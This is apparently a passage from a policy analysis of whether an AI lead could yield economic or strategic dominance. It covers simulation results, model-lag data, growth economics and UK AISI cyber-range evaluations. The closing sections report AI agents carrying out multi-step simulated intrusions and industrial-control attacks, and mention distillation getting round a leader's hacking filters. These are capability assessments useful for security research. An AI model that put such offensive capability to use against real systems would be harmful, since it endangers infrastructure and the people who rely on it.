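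### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with capital that adjusted either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, 20% to 24% of the runs converged, and 39% to 62% reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

For the leader's economy to become a hundred times the size of the follower's, starting from parity, it would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower could not match that spending even with its entire output, because one year of it would equal ten years of the follower's output.

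Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx), and these took about ten years on average. The other 82 runs took longer. Of those, 80 reached the gap through the hardware loop and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage before the gap becomes extreme.

The length of the head start mattered far less than whether technology reinforced itself. With fast capital, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with 100-fold outcomes from 46% to 62% and hardly changed the share that converged. Sytsma's counts imply that about 78% of runs with self-reinforcing technology had 100-fold outcomes, compared with about 5% of runs without it.

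He also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One package of measures, *full-stack denial*, attacks the leader's chips, infrastructure and learning together. In runs without self-reinforcing technology, it kept the income gap below 100-fold in 30% of cases when weak, 67% at medium strength and 93% when strong. With self-reinforcing technology, even the strong version worked in fewer than 12% of cases, and in the rest it delayed a 100-fold gap by a little over a year. A milder package, *ecosystem containment*, uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms to keep a rival's AI out of third countries. It worked in 10% to 19% of cases without self-reinforcing technology and in fewer than 1% with it.

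Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. It fits the other runs less well, because tripling the strength of denial without changing its timing tripled its success rate.

Part of the contrast comes from how he specified the measures. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which turns it negative only if it was already below 0.06, and the simulated values go up to 0.5. A follower that could steal the leader's research systems, or stop them from running, might do much better. The high success rates without self-reinforcement also come from only about 80 runs. A follower can deny chips to a leader only if it controls something the leader cannot get elsewhere. At present the leading country, the United States, is the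 one restricting exports of advanced chips.

### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The simulated percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive, meaning that technology reinforces itself, in five-eighths of the runs. Within his ranges, any positive λx eventually makes the lead diverge, whatever the other values are. Nearly all of the model's extreme outcomes depend on AI research reinforcing itself, which the model assumes in those runs and does not test.

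A reader who holds a different view of self-reinforcement can adjust the result. Weighting the two success rates, 78% and 5%, by five-eighths and three-eighths gives about 51%, the average over all the runs. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a one-in-five chance would get about 20%, and someone who gives it one in ten would get about 13%. These adjustments keep all the other assumptions and show how much the result depends on this one parameter.

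The upper limit of 0.5 rests on a long chain of assumptions. Sytsma starts from the finding that better software currently has the same effect as doubling the available computing power about every six months. He adds an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that automated research would make this progress three to six times as fast. He then takes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of it as relevant to the wider economy, and assumes the leader keeps a quarter of that after rivals imitate it. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year. Nobody has measured the quarter, which represents most of what the two camps disagree about. The calculation also supports only a constant advantage in the leader's rate of improvement. A positive λx is a stronger assumption, because it makes that advantage grow with the gap.

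The equations also set no limit on how large a gap can grow. If λx is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, a technology gap of 0.5 would grow to about 11,000 in 20 years. Because gaps are logarithms, that is a ratio with more than 4,700 digits. Sytsma acknowledges the problem and notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would grow very large but remain finite.

Some leads that count as "diverging" are small. Between 16% and 38% of runs diverge without reaching the 100-fold mark, and after 20 years the leader in these runs is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. The follower would still be a serious competitor for those two decades. Most runs end either close to parity or very far from it, and lowering the threshold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

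The ranges for learning and deployment are also generous. β and ρ each run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says neither has an empirical precedent. Their product averages 0.25, while λx × λz can never exceed 0.108 when both are negative. As a result, roughly 86% of the draws without self-reinforcing technology meet the condition for a runaway lead with ample hardware. Scarce hardware lets the follower catch up. All the runs that converge come from the three-eighths of draws with a negative λx, and more than half of those draws converge.

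Several simplifications in the model could skew its result in either direction. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, that the leader never loses control of it, and that other countries don't form alliances against the leader. If people remained necessary for much of the work, extra AI would add less to output, and the feedback loops that depend on deployment would weaken. The model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs by the follower, which could immediately put it ahead.

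The model is still useful because it proves that a leader can pull away even while its technology leaks, and it identifies hardware as the most likely obstacle. Sytsma also says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone. But the model cannot establish how strong each force actually is.

### How long leads have lasted so far

Measured leads are much shorter than three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

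The seven-week figure understates how long a company can lead, because a model can lose the top place to its own maker's next release. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held the record from September 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI led for more than six months. But no company's lead has lasted nearly as long as the leads assumed in the argument for dominance.

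The order between countries has been more stable. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The largest gap is just within Aschenbrenner's range of one to three years and less than half of Amodei's three years, so a three-year lead would require some new development.

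China has neither caught up nor fallen steadily further behind, so neither of the two simple explanations fits. Sytsma's equations can produce a steady gap if the leader has a continuing outside advantage, such as more chips or researchers, that just offsets what leaks to the follower. In his simulations, however, that advantage starts to fade after two years at most. A lead can therefore last for years without any feedback, but could end quickly if the outside advantage disappeared.

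The lag between open-weight and closed models is another measure of how long a lead lasts. It matters more for small groups, since anyone can download open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed one by four months on average from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch compared the best open model with the most recent record-holder that was not clearly better. The lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher than the record-holder's. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

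The same data give a lag of anywhere from four months to more than eight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains why such estimates vary so much. The result depends on whether the follower is compared with the leader's next-better or next-worse model. Fitting smooth trend lines to both sides avoids that choice but hides sudden jumps. The average Chinese lag of seven months appears longer than the open-weight lag of four, even though the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese. However, the two figures cover different periods, and Epoch AI may not have calculated them in the same way.

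A gap in scores can also look small while the gap in time remains substantial. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, led with the finding that China had nearly closed the performance gap. China could still be several months behind, because a follower that trails by only a few points may need half a year to gain them. Both measures matter for a test of dominance, because the time gap shows how long the leader has before its rival reaches the same level, and the performance gap shows what only the leader can do until then.

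### The gap in cyber skills

Overall scores may hide larger gaps in the skills that contribute most directly to power. One such skill is breaking into computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, compares two open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

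A lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models in most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them.

A later test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open-weight model, suggests that those jumps were harder to follow. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi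 K3 in none. Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so the American results reflect what the models' makers can use rather than what the public gets.

The gap offers defenders little reassurance, because one success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Followers' models can also be much cheaper to run. On the short tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later with similar results. On tasks that older models can already do, a follower could make more than 40 times as many attempts for the same money.

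### What followers owe to the leader

Rivals may catch up partly by using the leader's own releases. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3, and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. The Decoder links the accusation to the test results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Fable's answers would gain its general knowledge and programming skill but little of its hacking ability.

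This would explain why Kimi K3 does much worse on cyber tasks than on general tests, but it doesn't prove the accusation. Moonshot AI might have put less effort into cyber training, or the hardest attacks might require a larger model. If the explanation is correct, a leader can slow its followers by limiting what its public models will answer, and could slow them further by not releasing models at all.

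The measured lags reflect a market in which leading companies sell access to their best models within months of building them, since a company that hid its models would lose customers to the next-best supplier. A government that took over a project might not care about customers, and it could also stop publication and keep its researchers from moving abroad. These changes would reduce the leak that Sytsma's λx describes, and a lead that now lasts months might then last years. But the leader would learn less from use and earn less to spend on hardware, and those are the two sources of growth in Sytsma's loops. Someone could also still steal the weights without waiting for a release.

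Unreleased models also make the true lead harder to observe. Epoch AI can rank only models with enough public test results, and warns that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train for the public ones. Both problems make the lead look smaller than it is. AISI's tests slightly overstate the lead, because the institute did not tune the open models for the best possible results.

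### Whether AI research has begun to feed itself

A lead compounds through research only if AI speeds up AI research, the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, and the leader has more of this help than its rivals do. If every laboratory can rent a good programming assistant, they all speed up together and their order need not change. Sytsma derives the upper limit of λx by assuming that only the leader has automated its research.

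Work that AI cannot speed up also limits how much faster research can get. If such work takes up a third of research time today, research can become at most three times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly, and if it takes up a sixth, at most six times as fast. The obvious candidate is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. A better AI researcher might need fewer experiments, so this limit isn't fixed, but a laboratory can automate most of its programming and still fall well short of a threefold gain.

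Progress has accelerated once. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and Epoch AI points to a similar acceleration later that year in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. These advances can explain the acceleration even if AI was not speeding up AI research.

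The top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI were speeding up its own development, progress should have kept accelerating. The blogger scaling01 sees a second, more debatable change of trend in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out and models began to work more independently. Such a change would fit with automated research, which needs systems that can carry out long tasks alone, but one possible break in a noisy series is weak evidence.

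A straight line on the index doesn't rule out feedback either. The index is a statistical scale built from test results, and equal steps on it don't necessarily represent equal gains in what a system can do for research. AI assistance could also be making up for a slowdown that would otherwise have appeared as easy improvements ran out.

The order of the leading laboratories is better evidence about whether a lead compounds. A laboratory with a strong private feedback loop should become increasingly hard to overtake, but the top place has kept changing. The gap between leaders and followers shows no clear trend. On the general index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while their lag on AISI's cyber tasks fell by about a third. If technology had been reinforcing itself strongly throughout this period,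 the gap should have widened on both measures.

These observations count against the view that leads are already compounding, at least among released models. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research, because Aschenbrenner and others expect the feedback to start only then. A laboratory that reached that point first would start with a lead of months, like today's.

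Even a short lead could matter a great deal under those conditions. Suppose a follower stays seven months behind, the average for Chinese models since 2023. Sytsma assumes that better software is currently worth a doubling of computing power every six months. At that rate, the leader's software would be about 2.2 times as effective as the follower's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lead would make it about 11 times as effective, and at one month, 128 times. The follower would reach the leader's old level seven months later and could then begin the same acceleration, unless the leader had used those months to stop it.

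## From AI to economic and industrial output

A lead in AI is of little use until its holder turns it into something practical. Production matters because a country's economy supplies its weapons, chips and power stations and pays for what it buys abroad. People who expect AI to raise output quickly think it will first take over research, then run factories that build robots and more factories. Most economists expect much slower growth, because the work that AI can't do would hold back the rest.

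### AI as a research workforce

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the term *technology explosion* for a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. Their argument is that human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year, while the research effort AI can supply is growing, by their estimate, at least 25-fold a year. AI adds little to total research effort until it can do most of what researchers do, but after that the total would grow at AI's pace.

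They estimate the effect with a standard formula from growth economics:

rate of technological progress = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. It sets β at 2.4 because each advance makes the next one harder to find. With these values, 4% more research effort a year gives technological growth of 1.25% a year, which the paper takes as normal. Ten times that pace would need an immediate 21-fold jump in research effort and then growth of 40% a year, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold over the decade. Even in the paper's cautious scenario, where training runs can't get any bigger, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. Over ten years it grows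 about ten-million-fold, which by the formula gives more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, and drug trials take time no matter how clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not, that AI could plan each experiment far more carefully, and that robots could eventually run the laboratories. To allow for physical obstacles, they require more than ten times as much research effort, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, they consider a harsher version in which experiments increasingly have to wait for one another. Ten million times the effort then gives only about 13 times the normal pace, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under these assumptions the case for a century of progress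 in a decade "no longer seems clear."

It also matters which fields speed up. A century of progress in mathematics with none in metallurgy would do little for a shipyard.

### Robots that build factories

Today, extra machines have limited use without extra people to run them. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could build robots, and the robots could build more factories, mines and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an *industrial explosion*. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are used for copying, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They think doubling times of months are possible, and perhaps eventually days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week. The comparison is imperfect because robots, unlike flies, need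 chips that have to be made in chip plants.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the whole system of industries could grow if robots and chips replaced human labour and the system reinvested as much as possible. The estimate uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings they hold.

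Suppose an industry needs a dollar of equipment for every dollar of yearly output, and spends 30 cents of each dollar of output on materials and replacing worn-out parts. It can spend the other 70 cents on new equipment, so it can grow at a rate of 70% a year, and it doubles in about a year if new machines start work at once. Binder does the calculation for all industries together because steelmaking, for example, can't expand faster than its supply of furnaces, ore and electricity.

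By one estimate, output could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017 and no new science. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months, and without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years. Robots would also be an attractive investment, since a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or in 25 weeks if it worked only one 40-hour shift a week.

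These figures describe how fast an automated economy could grow once it exists, but building one would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Robot production grows much more slowly today, doubling about every three years on average across all types, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robots' joints, limits humanoid production to around 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Going from current output to ten million a year would take about nine doublings, or nearly three decades at the average pace. AGI would give investors a reason to expand production much faster, and Epoch AI expects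 the limit to rise, but output can't grow far above trend until new factories open.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and AI raises its growth to 20% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, each year. The ratio must triple for the country to match the rest of the world combined, which takes a little over seven years.

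This assumes that the country reaches 20% growth at once and sustains it for seven years, which no large economy has ever done. It also assumes that the country keeps its technology from spreading. If copying raised growth elsewhere to 10%, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost 13 years, and at 15% it would take about 26. Other countries must also let this happen, without an embargo or an attack. Even after the country produces more than everyone else combined, it would need another 30 years of 20% growth, against 3% elsewhere, to reach 99% of world output.

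The gap could widen faster if growth sped up as the economy got bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this case, in which more output buys more AI and robots, which produce still more output. It uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. If one bloc has 60 units of output initially growing at 6% a year and another has 40 units initially growing at 4%, then after 16 years the larger bloc has 1,500 units and the smaller about 111, which raises the larger bloc's share from 60% to 93%. Eight months later the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so its growth would have to slow before then.

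Trade undermines the simple version of this argument. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc with 75% of world output and outgrow the leader by the same logic. A country seeking dominance therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. This must mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current 25% share would exceed 100%.

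Forethought's main doubt about whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries could copy its technology. AI can direct people and machines, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If a German manufacturer paid for American AI to design and build better robots, it would have those robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

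A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AI does the research, because no human would know the secrets well enough to sell them. He thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, as long as nobody attacked or embargoed it. He may be right about research secrets, but customers can still take apart the robots they buy. The embargo condition also matters, because a small country would have to import most of its materials.

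A single company would find this harder still. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double its machinery and buildings every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about one year in the period just after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years. It later judged the scenario more plausible for the far more capable AI that an intelligence explosion might produce. The company would also have to keep its own government from stepping in the whole time.

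### Bottlenecks and weak links

The case against explosive growth is that tasks AI can't do would limit the whole economy, just as they limit research. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI does eight of those hours' work instantly. If all the staff move to the remaining two hours, they can make five times as many products. In general, speeding up a share *s* of the work in a fixed chain of tasks raises output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*).

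Economists often call the slow steps weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, which he named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

A real economy is more flexible than a fixed chain, since it can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is 1 or more, enough software could make up for any shortage of electricians. When it is below 1, every kind of task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if AI performs some tasks with infinite productivity while the output of all the others stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, total output rises by a factor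 of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% of costs | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, unlimited cognitive work of every kind would raise output by less than a fifth.

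But the formula leaves the freed workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the ceiling for the 80% case would rise from 2 to 10 at a σ of 0.3, and from 5 to 25 at a σ of 0.5. Binder assumes this kind of movement when he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. However, retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, and an AI leader might not have that long.

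The elasticity also explains much of the gap between these economists and MacAskill and Moorhouse, who use an elasticity of exactly 1 when they allow for physical obstacles. With the same laboratories and ten million times as much thinking, their calculation gives about 80,000 times as much research. With an elasticity of 0.5, and thinking still making up 70% of research costs, it would give at most 3.3 times as much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which supports the economists' side, although the estimate comes from an economy in which no machine could invent substitutes for whatever was scarce.

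Growth can still accelerate as machines take over more of the weak links. Past growth also depended on such automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the American private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A country with a quarter of world output, growing at 10% a year against 3% elsewhere, would need almost 17 years to outproduce the rest of the world combined.

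Neither scenario is a firm forecast. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Even the fast scenario assumes that AI automates work no faster than computers did in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

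### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise the role of institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers may invent AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build products from them, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and airlines want proof from real use before they rely on a new system.

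Unlike electric motors, AI can work on the obstacles to its own use. It could redesign the factory, draft the permit applications, train the staff and help design robots for jobs that are hard to fill. Binder argues that AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled workers, whom firms already know how to employ, than like cars or trains. He adds that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption hardly matter.

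That is reasonable for estimating when an industrial explosion might happen. In a contest between states, however, a few years could be the entire lead, and the rival could have equivalent AI before the leader's own economy had changed. AI can write a permit application in seconds, but an official still has to approve it. A government that saw its survival at stake could waive its own rules to remove some of the delay, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would take just as long.

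Voluntary restraint might not last either. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discusses how competition makes slow growth hard to sustain, because a country that kept robots out would fall behind one that let them in.

### Who gains when a technology spreads

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from *general-purpose technologies*, which are useful in almost every industry, and that they go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, whoever invented it. He disputes the common view that power goes to the country that leads the newest industries.

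Ding compares three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it had many mechanics who could install and adapt machinery in ordinary trades. In the second, Germany had the better chemists, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next. In the late twentieth century Japan took over much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States as many observers expected. Ding's explanation is that American firms used computers across far more of the economy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to policy, describing the contest with China as a marathon to spread AI rather than a sprint to AGI.

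Ding's pattern rests on only three cases, and in all of them people did the work of adopting the technology. Ding's explanation depends on a broad supply of ordinary engineers. An AI that could install, explain and maintain itself would do those engineers' work for anyone with access to it, so a country's trained workforce would no longer give it an advantage. If the leader sold access to everyone, the advantage would pass to whoever had the most factories and electricity and the fewest obstacles to changing how they were used. If the leader kept the AI to itself, the inventor would gain most, contrary to Ding's pattern.

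China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector, could do well if access to AI were open. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between MacAskill and Tom Davidson, asks whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such a state might reinvest more of its output and ignore environmental rules. If so, controlling the best models would not guarantee the United States control of the industrial output they make possible.

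### Adoption and productivity so far

The US Census Bureau surveys a large, rotating sample of American firms every two weeks and asks whether they use AI. Figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026, show that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in four to five years. The survey counts a bakery and a car maker equally, so this share may understate how much of the economy AI has reached. It also includes firms that use a chatbot to write emails, so it overstates how deeply AI has changed the way firms work.

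AI has made the most progress in programming, and the results there look like a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The fixed-chain arithmetic can produce this gap. If coding were about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%. The 36% is inferred from the two results and assumes that more activity means faster work, but some of the extra code may have been of little use. The 56% ceiling would rise if AI took over testing, design and deciding what to build.

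Large companies report a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before. Managers may not know how AI has affected their profits, and competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers, so output could have risen even where respondents reported no effect on profit.

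All three sources are consistent with the view that AI spreads like a normal technology. But they measure AI that helps human workers inside existing firms, and the industrial explosion would begin only when AI and robots could replace those workers. If that point were near, software releases should start to catch up with the amount of code being written, and robot production should start to double much faster than every three years.

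AI could cause harm quickly even if output grows slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner. Much faster growth requires automating nearly every link in an economy, but an attacker may need to break only one to damage it, for instance by hacking the financial system.

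## Power over critical infrastructure

An attacker does not need a large economy to damage another country's. The fastest route to dominance that Aschenbrenner describes relies on hacking alone, and a state that could switch off a rival's electricity and water at will would have a powerful weapon even before it built any drone factories. But "control of infrastructure" can mean getting into a system, disrupting it, threatening to disrupt it, or running it.

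A hacker with a stolen password can read a city water company's customer records, but this gives him no influence over the water. To stop the pumps, he has to reach the equipment that controls them and know what each pump and valve does in that plant. To use the pumps as a threat, he has to keep that access for weeks or months, through software updates and security checks, and make a demand that the city believes he can enforce. Running the company is harder still, because someone has to deliver chemicals, repair pipes and work the night shift.

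| Level of power | What it needs beyond the level before | How the victim can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A flaw in the software or a stolen password | Fix the flaw, change the password |
| Disrupting | Knowledge of the particular plant and a way to cause a physical effect | Switch to manual control, repair the damage |
| Holding at risk | Lasting access and a credible demand | Find the intruder, or accept the damage |
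| Running | Staff, supplies and physical possession | Refuse to work, retake the site |

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a plant he knows nothing about by wiping every computer he can reach, but he can't choose what happens there or reverse it.

A government can display its missiles without making them less useful, but a hacker who proves that he is inside a power grid prompts the victim to search for him. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, explained in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that hackers have to hide their access at least until they use it, because a victim who discovers it can revoke passwords, fix flaws and remove the malicious software. If a hacker caused a small outage in one city to threaten the others, every other city would search its systems too.

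### What AI can do on simulated networks

The British institute AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. It compared open-weight and closed models on its main range, "The Last Ones", which involves a 32-step attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks, and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database.

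Progress on it has been fast. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the attack. AISI estimates that a full run at that budget cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

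No model finished the range until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The gap between the two Mythos versions could easily be due to chance, since each made only ten attempts, but both finished a range that no earlier model had, and a second company's model finished it too.

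A smaller range, "Cooling Tower", bears more directly on infrastructure. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that opens valves and trips circuit breakers. The most recent models in AISI's first study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. The April version of Mythos Preview also failed, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. The May version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. This is good evidence that a model can carry an attack through to simulated industrial equipment without help, but weaker evidence about a real plant, where the intruder may face decades of undocumented modifications.

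Both ranges also leave out most of what protects a real network. The model starts with access, faces no security staff or defensive software, and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building ranges with active defences. The lack of a penalty for alarms could matter a great deal. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that current models tend to attack noisily, in ways that defenders can detect fairly easily. A real company might detect such an attack and shut the model out within the hour.

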